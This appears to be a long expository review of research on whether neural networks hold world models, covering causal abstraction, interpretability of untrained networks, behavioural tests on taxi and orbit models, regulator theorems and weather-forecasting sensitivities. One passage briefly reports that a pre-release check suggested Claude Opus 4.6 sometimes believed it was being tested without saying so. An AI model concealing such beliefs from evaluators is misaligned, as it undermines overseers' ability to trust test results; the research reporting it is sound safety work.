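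For braking, the algorithm might be "compute v²/2, then divide by μg". Researchers run the network on a car at 22 m/s, copy the part of the activity that is supposed to hold v²/2, and paste it into a run on a car at 20 m/s. They make the same swap in the algorithm, which then gives 35.2 m. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

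Researchers first have to find the right part of the activity. They do this with an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges the activity so that each of the algorithm's values has its own place. They train the map to make the swaps succeed. Most work assumes a linear map, which amounts to rotating the activity, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a limit the definition is trivial, because any algorithm that solves the same task as a network is an abstraction of that network. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and can produce every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. They argue that real networks come close to meeting these conditions.

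The proof works because the map itself can do the algorithm's computation. Each input produces a distinct pattern of activity, so the map can match each pattern to the value the algorithm would have at that point. When someone replaces that value, the map can convert the result back into a pattern that produces the output the algorithm would give.

A roundabout way to compute braking distance is to cube the speed v, then divide by 2vμg. This gives the right answer for any moving car, and at 20 m/s the intermediate value is 8,000. Replacing that value with 10,648, the cube for a car at 22 m/s, should change the output to 38.8 m. With a complicated enough map, one could find the 8,000 in the braking network and make the swap produce 38.8 m, even if the network had never cubed anything.

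### Finding algorithms in untrained networks

Even if a map exists, it might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. One task used sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", where the right continuation is "Anna". They looked for an algorithm that first checks whether the second sentence starts with the same person as the first, and then names the other person. They tested some of the smaller Pythia language models, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights had learned the task.

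With a complicated map, Sutter and colleagues could align the algorithm with models of every size they tested. They got perfect accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. They measured accuracy on cases they had not used to train the map, so the map had not simply memorised its examples. A random network can't contain an algorithm for working out who received a key, so the map must have supplied it.

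*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general problem. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions because the standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. In AI, attribution methods, probes and even causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of random networks. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives.

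How closely a model aligned with the algorithm depended heavily on which maps were allowed. With a linear map, the Pythia model with 410 million weights aligned almost perfectly only once it was fully trained, and the alignment improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy. As training went on, simpler maps were enough. Even complicated maps failed in another task, in which a small network had to say whether two pairs of inputs were alike in the same way. They could not align the network with an algorithm that begins by copying the first input, and their accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, apparently because the maps were too small.

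The theorem makes "there is some mapping from the network to the algorithm" useless as a definition of having a model, but it doesn't undermine a finding such as the sentiment neuron, where the map is a single number.

But networks may store some things in ways a linear map can't read. The braking network, for example, could add 2 ln v, −ln μ and a constant, then convert the total into metres. A linear probe for v²/2 would do poorly, although one for ln v would succeed. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map to allow, and call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

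Linear maps are a good place to start because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers, so the next layer can directly use whatever a linear probe can read. The case for linear maps therefore rests on how the network is built rather than on what people find easy to follow. The network may also be able to use information in other forms, since several layers together can compute more than one can.

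### When a network has too many explanations

Even strict tests can fail to single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two middle layers of three units each, small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit. A circuit is a part of the network, and it is perfect if it still gives all the right answers when everything else is removed.

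They found 85 perfect circuits, then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activity. They found an average of 536 such interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms, and found 159 places in the network where one or the other passed every interchange test.

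Larger networks had even more circuit interpretations, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000 as the middle layers grew from two units to five. Choosing the simplest interpretation didn't narrow them down to one.

XOR is an unusually weak test because many different mechanisms can agree on its four cases. When the researchers trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates, which suggests that the small number of cases matters. Far fewer mechanisms can get thousands of different sums right. But the researchers also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a network that told handwritten zeros from ones, so a more realistic task doesn't remove the problem on its own.

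Some of the explanations may also be compatible, since a network with redundant parts can contain two circuits that are each sufficient on their own. But the 45,500 explanations can't all be compatible, because many of them assign different gates to the same units.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that none of this matters as long as an explanation lets people predict and control the network. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the same motion in different terms. Other researchers had worried that an intervention can activate normally dormant pathways and so give a false picture of how the network works. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations were still useful for prediction and control.

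This is a problem for anyone who claims to have found the one model inside a network, and equally for the explainability criterion. If thousands of explanations of the same network pass the available tests, the criterion has to specify which of them people must be able to give. If any of them will do, people can meet the criterion with a false account of the network. Requiring the true explanation avoids this, but it implies that there is a fact about how the network works that doesn't depend on what people can explain.

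### Where people come back in

Li and colleagues' definition still relies on people in some cases. It requires φ, the function from the world to the simplified state, to be simple. If the world is a set of sums, mathematicians have standard ways to define "simple". Nobody has a mathematical description of a living room or a reviewer's mood, so for such cases Li and colleagues suggest limiting φ to functions that people can describe in terms they reasonably understand. In practice this often means asking people to label examples. Li and colleagues admit that this class of functions is vague.

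A defender of the explainability criterion might take this as a concession. If any mapping between a network and a model counts, every network has every model, and the proposed limit is that people must be able to understand the mapping. So perhaps the definition should refer to people.

But a person can understand what a model is about without being able to explain how the network uses it. To label a review as favourable, they need to know what a favourable review is, but not why a particular word changes the network's next letter. The person who labelled the reviews and the researcher who held the unit fixed could both do their work without meeting the explainability criterion.

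The restriction is also meant to keep φ simple, but requiring human interpretability is only one way to do that. For braking, we can use physics instead. As the car slows down, v²/2 falls by 6.87 for every metre of dry road, whatever the speed, which makes it easy to work out where the car will stop. The cube of the speed doesn't fall by a fixed amount per metre. This difference is a fact about braking and doesn't depend on people having the concept of energy.

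The defender could reply that what counts as simple depends on the language. In a language with a single word for v³ and none for v², the silly algorithm would look shorter. I can't see a way to remove this dependence completely, and for things like moods or good manners, we may have only human concepts to judge by. In those cases a model has to match human concepts because its target is partly made of them, but that reason doesn't apply to brakes.

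For targets that don't depend on people, the restriction makes more sense as a limit on what researchers can test. Suppose a weather network tracks some combination of pressure and humidity that meteorologists have never named, and changing it alters the forecast in a regular way. Researchers who only look for named quantities will miss it, even though the network uses it.

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi go further in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that networks contain explanations, which researchers can extract. A network that handles new cases must have picked up some of the structure in its training data, so its internal steps are an implicit account of how it reaches each answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal version of this account the ur-explanation. A person's explanation is faithful to the extent that its steps match the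 network's activity layer by layer, so matching the outputs isn't enough.

On this view, people have to extract the explanation, but it exists in the network whether or not they do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat whether people could understand what they extracted as a separate question. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, and in their view the success of the whole field depends on it. If it were false, networks could still contain ur-explanations that nobody could follow.

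They also argue that each network has just one ur-explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the thousands of explanations of the XOR network. Both could be true if the complete activity of a network is a single set of facts, and different explanations arise when people simplify it. A faithful explanation would then have to account for more of the activity than the tests on the XOR network required.

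### How much researchers can explain in large models

The sentiment neuron is one unit, and the XOR network has six units in its middle layers. Large language models have millions, and researchers disagree about how much of these models anyone will be able to explain.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that poor tools and fixable flaws in early networks caused much of the apparent mixing of unrelated concepts in the same units. For years most researchers thought that networks did mix concepts this way, and that people would have to untangle them before they could study anything. In a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started, researchers could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons, even by their most generous measure. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion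 weights, roughly 90 per cent of the neuron responses had one main function, another 7 per cent had two related functions, and only 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak a response one includes. Even if the figures hold up, knowing what each neuron responds to would not by itself explain why changing a word changes the answer. That would also require tracing how a great many neurons act on one another.

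For years, the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. A complete account has proved difficult. Over the past year the team has turned to work that could help with AI safety within 18 months, such as catching bad behaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had similarly moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

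Two of the best-equipped teams in the field have stopped making a full explanation their main goal, though both still study what their models represent. These decisions are partly about priorities, so they don't prove that complete accounts are impossible. Lindsey also gives the growing need for safety work as a reason.

Some newer tools are still simple maps. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a "lens" that reads concepts from the middle layers of a language model. It combines derivatives from many positions in a text into one linear map for each layer, and leaves out groups of activity patterns that give poor readings. In their tests, it picked up the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning better than earlier versions did.

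Other tools are complex. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two language models to study a third. One describes the third model's activity in words, and the other reconstructs the activity from the description. They train the pair to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. In a pre-release check of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested and didn't say so.

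A whole language model is about as complicated a map as anyone could choose, so the worry that a map may supply its own findings applies fully here. The reconstruction is a partial safeguard, because the second model couldn't rebuild the activity from a description that ignored it. But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and a false one could still carry the information needed to rebuild the activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt.

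## Inferring a model from behaviour alone

Researchers can apply a behavioural criterion without the access to a network's internal activity that probes and interventions require. By this criterion, a system has a model of a target if its responses fit one consistent structure of states and transitions, whether or not anyone can explain how it produces them. A state is everything about the target that affects what can happen next, and a transition is a step from one state to another. For a taxi, the state might be the intersection it has reached, and the transitions are the turns it can take from there.

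A system that nobody understands can meet the behavioural criterion, so this criterion is a direct rival to the explainability criterion. Researchers can also use it to study systems whose owners keep the weights secret.

### Two histories, one state

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea for targets with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street maps. A network recovers such a target if the sequences of moves it treats as possible are exactly the legal ones. In principle we can check this one move at a time, because a network that is right about the next move after every history is also right about every longer sequence.

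Real networks make a few errors, and a low error rate can be very weak evidence that a system has a model. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect-4 with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column.

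A better test comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages. For any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. The sequence may be long, so a test of only the next move can miss the difference.

Vafa and colleagues built two metrics on this idea. The compression metric takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction metric takes two histories that lead to different states and compares the continuations the network allows after each. Its recall is the share of the real differences between the states that the network reproduces, and its precision is the share of the network's differences that are real. The random Connect-4 program allows the same moves after every history, so its compression score is perfect but its recall is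 zero.

To compute these scores, a tester needs the true rules, a way to run the network, and a probability threshold for deciding which moves the network allows, since networks give almost every move at least a tiny probability. Vafa and colleagues set the threshold at 1 per cent.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on taxi routes, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One transformer learned from the shortest routes between real pick-up and drop-off points. Another learned from routes that were shortest after the length of each street was randomly changed to roughly imitate traffic. A third learned from random walks.

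All three networks did very well on the usual tests. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes for new trips were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. A linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the networks' activity more than 90 per cent of the time. Results on the new metrics were less favourable.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
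|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | almost 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The true map | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network rarely confused different places, but about half the time it allowed different continuations depending on how the taxi had reached an intersection. The other two networks did badly on every new measure.

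Vafa and colleagues then forced the networks to take detours, replacing some of their turns with random legal ones while keeping the destination within reach. The share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99 to 69 per cent with 1 per cent of turns replaced, and to 8 per cent with 10 per cent replaced. With three-quarters of its turns replaced, the random-walk network still gave valid routes for 74 per cent of trips, or 51 per cent when the replacement was always the legal turn it had ranked lowest.

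They also reconstructed the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes, adding a false street only when a route couldn't fit the real ones. The map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. To check whether occasional slips could explain this, they randomly corrupted turns in correct routes at the network's error rate. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

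### A bad map or a lost taxi

Some of the trouble came from too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the random walks for six passes instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. An ordinary transformer then scored 0.65 on compression and gave valid routes for 85 per cent of trips with random detours. Training a network to predict its own next internal state raised these figures to 0.71 and 95 per cent. But a network trained with another method scored only 0.32 on compression and still gave valid routes for 87 per cent of trips with detours. A low compression score therefore doesn't always mean that a network will handle detours badly.

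A network can also learn to merge histories too readily. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a very simple system on two routes, one from A through C to E and the other from B through D to E. When trained to predict only the next step, it learned only the steps in the data. When trained to predict two steps ahead as well, it also strengthened the step from A to D because C and D both lead to E, even though that step never occurs in the data. On larger graphs, predicting several steps ahead made the network's activity for different routes to the same place more alike, but also encouraged illegal shortcuts of this kind.

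Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, challenge the main conclusion of the taxi study. They looked inside the same random-walk network and found an accurate map. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell from the network's activity, with at least 90 per cent accuracy, whether the taxi was there. In 89 per cent of cases, linear probes also recovered where a legal turn leads. The network used this information. When they edited its activity to represent the taxi at a different intersection next to its goal, the network usually chose the turn that reached the goal from the new position.

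They traced the illegal turns to how the network tracks its position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. Late in a long trip, if the goal is still far away, the pattern for the true position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can take over. The network then chooses a turn that would be legal somewhere else. About one in a thousand positions would put a taxi in this situation during training, compared with about one in twenty when the network generated routes for the reconstructed map. Strengthening the pattern for the correct intersection raised the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

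The compression score had a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection. In every pair, including the 94 that had failed the compression test, the activity after both routes encoded the correct intersection. The errors came later, during the continuations, which often took the taxi on long, difficult trips. They could lower the score from 0.98 to 0.17 by moving the goal further away without changing the two initial routes.

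This doesn't show that all the taxi networks had good maps. In the one trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13 per cent of intersections, so its poor behavioural scores were a fair sign that its map was poor. But the random-walk network had a good map and still behaved as if it didn't. People who know a city well can also lose track of where they are, and the directions they then give may not fit any map.

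A behaviourist could answer that better behavioural tests would have distinguished a bad map from a bad sense of position, and that seems partly right. Varying the length of the trips could have revealed that the errors were concentrated in long ones, without any need to examine the network's internals. It would have been much harder to discover from behaviour that the correct intersection was still present in the network's activity when it chose an illegal turn.

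### A network that predicts orbits

A system might also do well on the task it learned but be of little use on others. Kepler could predict where the planets would be, but Newton's laws also apply to falling apples and the tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a behavioural test for this, called an inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a learning system's tendency to prefer some answers when the data fit several. The test briefly trains an already trained network on a few examples of a new task, then examines what it predicts for other inputs.

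Suppose the new task depends only on the state of the target, such as the position on a game board. If the network's bias follows the state, two histories that lead to the same state should get the same answer on every such task, while histories that lead to different states should get different answers on at least some of them. No individual answer has to be correct, because a few examples usually leave many possibilities open.

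They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variance in the planets' positions. Then they trained it further to predict gravitational force, which obeys

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is the gravitational constant. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points. The network's predictions for the other points were poor.

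Vafa and colleagues also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its answers followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, all of them nonsense. Three of them, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), don't include distance. As a check, they applied the same procedure to a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and it recovered Newton's law every time.

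For our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces in each orbit so that the planet's mass dropped out. The result there therefore can't be explained by the objection that a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so no network could work out the mass, or therefore the force, from positions alone. They also found much the same failure with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose movements do reveal their masses.

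In Othello, networks tended to give similar answers for different boards that allowed the same next moves. This may not mean that they track legal moves instead of the board, because the taxi network that Beckmann and colleagues studied also stored intersections with the same legal turns close together and could still tell them apart. Training on Othello games also helped a great deal with new tasks. A transformer trained on games later learned to identify which colour had more discs with 96 per cent accuracy, against 75 per cent for one that started from scratch.

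Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the orbit result to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated symbols. The network therefore had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

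What their networks learned then depended on how far back they could look. With 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, the force came out almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. This makes sense, because over a short time step Δt the motion obeys approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

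A network given only two of a planet's positions has to compute the planet's acceleration, which is the force on it divided by its mass. Networks given a long record of positions can fit a curve and extend it, and they predicted more accurately.

The comparison with the earlier experiment isn't exact. Every sun in Liu and colleagues' simulations had the same mass, while Vafa and colleagues used suns from half to five times the mass of ours. Two positions aren't enough to determine the sun's mass, so the two-position method would need changes to work on Vafa and colleagues' data. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and didn't repeat the force-prediction test, so we don't know whether their networks would pass it.

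Still, Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural test can only compare a network with a structure specified in advance. Failing the comparison with Newton is good evidence against a Newtonian model, but the network may still have a model of another kind. A network that fits ellipses, for example, follows a consistent structure that isn't Newton's.

### The good regulator theorem

Experiments like these test one network at a time. A more ambitious approach is to prove that any system with certain abilities must have a model, whatever its internal structure.

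In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper whose title claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator keeps some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. They measured steadiness by the entropy of the outcome Z,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

which is zero when the outcome is always the same. A regulator is optimal if no other makes the entropy lower. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator must be a homomorphic image of the system, which means that each state of the system corresponds to a single state of the regulator, although several states of the system may share one. The original proof, as *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes, assumes that the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state and that nothing in the process is random.

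The theorem has no condition about human understanding, so it would apply to a regulator that nobody could explain. But it proves less than the title suggests. It requires only one fixed response to each state of the system, which a thermostat can give by looking up the heater setting for each temperature in a table. Li and colleagues doubt the theorem's relevance to neural networks, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real situations.

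Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, point out that Conant and Ashby's proof covers only regulators with no unnecessary complexity, so it doesn't show that every good regulator is a model. Their own theorem covers every good regulator, including one that senses only part of its environment, but it uses a different notion of a model. Whenever a system succeeds at regulation, an outside observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses more, whether or not anyone actually does so.

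A model inferred from behaviour alone can be trivial. Suppose a device has to keep a marble at the bottom of a bowl. It succeeds by doing nothing, and an observer can attribute to it the single unchanging belief that marbles roll downhill. A theorem that attributes a model to this device doesn't establish whether a network has an interesting one.

### Agents that cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, reach a stronger conclusion by requiring much more of the agent. They assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment, and that the best decision depends on what the environment is like. Both are true of an agent that decides each morning whether to take an umbrella in case of rain. They also assume that we know what the agent is trying to achieve. In this example, we can suppose that taking the umbrella is worthwhile if the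 chance of rain is above 50 per cent.

The demanding premise is that the agent chooses well after a wide range of changes to its environment. Suppose the agent should take an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 0.5. We tell the agent that a machine will make it rain with probability p and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is r, the total chance is p + (1 − p)r. We raise p until the agent starts taking the umbrella. If it switches at p = 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625r = 0.5, so we can infer from the agent's choices alone that r is 0.2.

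We can also learn about causes from an agent's behaviour. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing its needle down doesn't cause it. An agent that takes an umbrella whenever the needle is low, even after we tell it that we pushed the needle ourselves, will make bad decisions. If the agent always chooses well, we can infer from its reactions to such changes which things affect the rain.

Richens and Everitt proved that, in almost all environments that meet their assumptions, an optimal agent's choices determine the whole network of causes that affect its utility, along with all the probabilities. In their proof, they recover this network by finding the points at which the agent's decision flips, much as we did with the umbrella. If the agent falls short of the best possible result by a small amount δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities are at most proportional to δ, and the recovered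 network may lack weak causal links. They also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose nearly optimally when the environment changes.

The exceptions are finely balanced cases. For instance, some quantity might affect only how variable the weather is, and not the average result. The agent could then ignore it and do just as well on average.

### Recovering probabilities from goals

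Deciding whether to carry an umbrella doesn't change the weather, but most of a robot's actions change its surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents of this second kind. It assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can see the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another stays constant over time.

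The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, including either-or goals. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose that a robot's push opens a stiff door 80 per cent of the time. The robot's choices can reveal this probability. We ask it to push the door 100 times and let it choose whether to aim for at most k openings or more than k. We also ask it to signal its choice with its first action. A good agent picks "more than k" when k is small and switches at about k = 80. We can find the switching point by trying different values of k, then divide it by 100 to get the probability.

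For P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.06. Longer goals can make up for poor performance. The bound is also 0.06 for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) on goals of 1,001 steps. The bound is less informative for rare events. If P = 0.001, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, it is 0.005, almost five times the probability itself, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about such events.

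The theorem doesn't hold for agents that only pursue immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can infer useful limits on those probabilities from the agent's choices, even if every choice is perfect.

The procedure uses only the agent's choices, and a computer could carry it out, so nobody has to understand the agent. The weak point is the premise that the agent is competent at every goal up to a certain length. The proof needs only a small selection of those goals, though, and in experiments the method worked with agents that fell well short of the requirement. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that real agents are never equally good at everything, and gives separate guarantees for each transition, so an agent could have an accurate model of doors and a poor one of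 stairs.

### The tic-tac-toe table

In the theorem on goals, an agent "contains" a model if its choices determine the probabilities, so any agent that makes those choices contains one, even if it looks up each action in an enormous table. A lookup table can also satisfy the taxi metrics. Li and colleagues don't count their tic-tac-toe table as a model of the game, but it would get perfect scores for compression and distinction, and a map reconstructed from its answers would match the game exactly.

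The full table has 549,946 entries, one for every legal sequence of moves, but these lead to only 5,478 different positions. If two sequences lead to the same position, the table has two entries that happen to agree. Nothing in the program connects them, so someone could correct a mistake in one without affecting the other. Li and colleagues add that most arguments about world models are really about how systems work and whether they will cope with new cases, and a perfect score on the old cases doesn't settle either question.

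A behaviourist can accept that the table has a model. Anyone could recover the 5,478 positions by merging the entries that allow the same continuations, so the table contains the structure of the game in some sense. But the person merging the entries then does most of the computation needed to identify the positions, as a probe does when it is too complicated.

It seems better to test a wider range of behaviour. We could ask the table which player would win if a line of three lost the game instead of winning it, or give it a few examples of a new task, as in the orbit experiment. The table has no entries for either. A critic can always imagine a bigger table that does, but each new kind of question multiplies its size.

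The behaviourist's best reply is that tic-tac-toe is one of the few games small enough for a complete table. In the map of Manhattan, just over two streets lead out of each intersection on average, so there are roughly 10³³ routes of 99 turns from any starting point. A network with 1.5 billion weights can't store them separately. To handle them all correctly, it would have to treat many different routes to the same intersection alike, and so it would have the connection that the tic-tac-toe table lacks.

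This reply works well for rich targets, although it relies on the network's size as well as its behaviour. It also assumes that the network handles nearly all the cases, but testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. The network trained on shortest routes gave valid directions for almost every ordinary trip despite having a very poor map, presumably by relying on heuristics that failed when there were a few detours. The reply doesn't help with small targets, such as the braking network's 969 cases, because the network may have room to store every answer.

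## Weather forecasting networks compared with physics

The atmosphere is far too varied for a network to store an answer for every case, and scientists already have good physics-based simulations of it. Researchers can therefore test a forecasting network in a way that most learned systems don't allow, by calculating exactly how its forecast depends on the weather it starts from and comparing the result with the same calculation for a simulation.

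Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, propose judging networks by sensitivity fidelity as well as by forecast errors. Sensitivity fidelity is how closely a learned system's input-output sensitivities match those of the target or of a trusted physical model. This suggests another rival to the explainability criterion, that a network has a model of the atmosphere if its forecasts respond to changes as the atmosphere would.

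### Running a forecast backwards

Pangu-Weather was one of the first networks to outperform the best physics-based forecasts. It takes in the temperature, humidity, wind and height of 13 pressure levels, plus four surface quantities, on a quarter-degree grid, which comes to about 72 million numbers. It outputs the same quantities for a later time, and feeding them back in extends the forecast. The network learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

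Finding the sensitivities by changing one input at a time would take 72 million runs. Backpropagation, the procedure that networks use in training, finds them all in one backward pass. Suppose three towns, A, B and C, lie in a row from west to east in a steady west wind. Each hour, a town's new temperature is 0.2 times its own old temperature plus 0.8 times that of its western neighbour. To find what affects the temperature in C two hours from now, we start at the end and work back:

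| Time | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In two hours | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| In one hour | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Now | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Warming A by one degree now will warm C by 0.64 degrees in two hours. The sensitivity has moved upwind, to where the air is coming from.

In general, let N be one step of the forecast, x₀ the initial atmosphere, xₖ the atmosphere after k steps, and J the quantity of interest, such as the wind energy over a bay. Then

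∇J(x₀) = N′(x₀)ᵀ N′(x₁)ᵀ … N′(xₖ₋₁)ᵀ ∇J(xₖ)

N′ is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input, and ᵀ means we read the table from outputs back to inputs. The software never has to write out the whole table.

An adjoint model does the same for a physics-based simulation. It is a separate program that carries sensitivities backwards through the simulation's equations, and it is hard to write and maintain. A network doesn't need one. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used a network's gradients to find the starting conditions that best reproduce a later sequence of weather. They note that this closely resembles older work with adjoints.

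Both methods give slopes at one starting point, and these slopes are less useful for large changes and long forecasts. Backpropagation gives the network's slopes accurately even if they are wrong for the atmosphere.

### Cyclone Xynthia

*Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) compares a network's sensitivities with those from an adjoint model for Cyclone Xynthia, which struck western Europe in February 2010. The network was FourCastNet v2, according to the blog post *sensitivity fields* (2025). It forecasts six hours at a time, so the study's 36-hour forecast took six steps.

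Both sets of sensitivities were for the kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay at the end of the 36 hours, and they had very similar spatial structures. The researchers then used them to change the initial weather by about as much as the uncertainty in the observations. When they ran both systems forward, the effects on the storm were also similar.

The match is less exact than it sounds. The maps in CW3E's notice about the study (2025) compare the network's sensitivity to the total water vapour in a column of air with the adjoint's sensitivity to water vapour, and the network's sensitivity to air temperature with the adjoint's sensitivity to potential temperature, which corrects for pressure. The maps also use different colour scales, so they show that the patterns agree but not whether the sizes do. The comparison covers only one storm. Still, nobody had trained the network to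 get its sensitivities right, and a system that had only learned which weather maps tend to follow one another might have shown sensitivities anywhere on the map.

Other networks have done less well. *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) compared GraphCast's and NeuralGCM's sensitivities to their inputs with those from the adjoint of a physics-based model. The networks' sensitivities were partly similar to the physics-based model's but contained unphysical noise, especially in vertical slices through the atmosphere.

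Chen, Zhan and colleagues point out that in all these comparisons the network and the simulation differ in their variables, grids and starting data, so a mismatch may not mean the network is wrong. By the same reasoning, even a perfect network wouldn't match the adjoint exactly.

### Four experiments with larger changes

Another way to test a network is to make a change that physicists understand well and watch what follows. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather. They started from an average of many years' weather, x̄, which is smoother than any real day. The network would normally make this average drift, so they subtracted the drift at every step:

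x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

Here f is any heating that Hakim and Masanam added during the run. Without heating or a change to the starting conditions, the atmosphere in this set-up stays the same, so anything that happens must be a response to one of them. They expected a local change to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevented that.

The first experiment warmed part of the tropics by 0.1 degrees a day. Winds near the heating formed the pattern theory predicts, and waves spread slowly into both hemispheres over 20 days. The second experiment put a trough of low pressure at the start of the North Pacific storm track. The trough grew into a realistic chain of storms, including small, intense ones called polar lows. In summer conditions, the storms were much weaker and the polar lows didn't appear.

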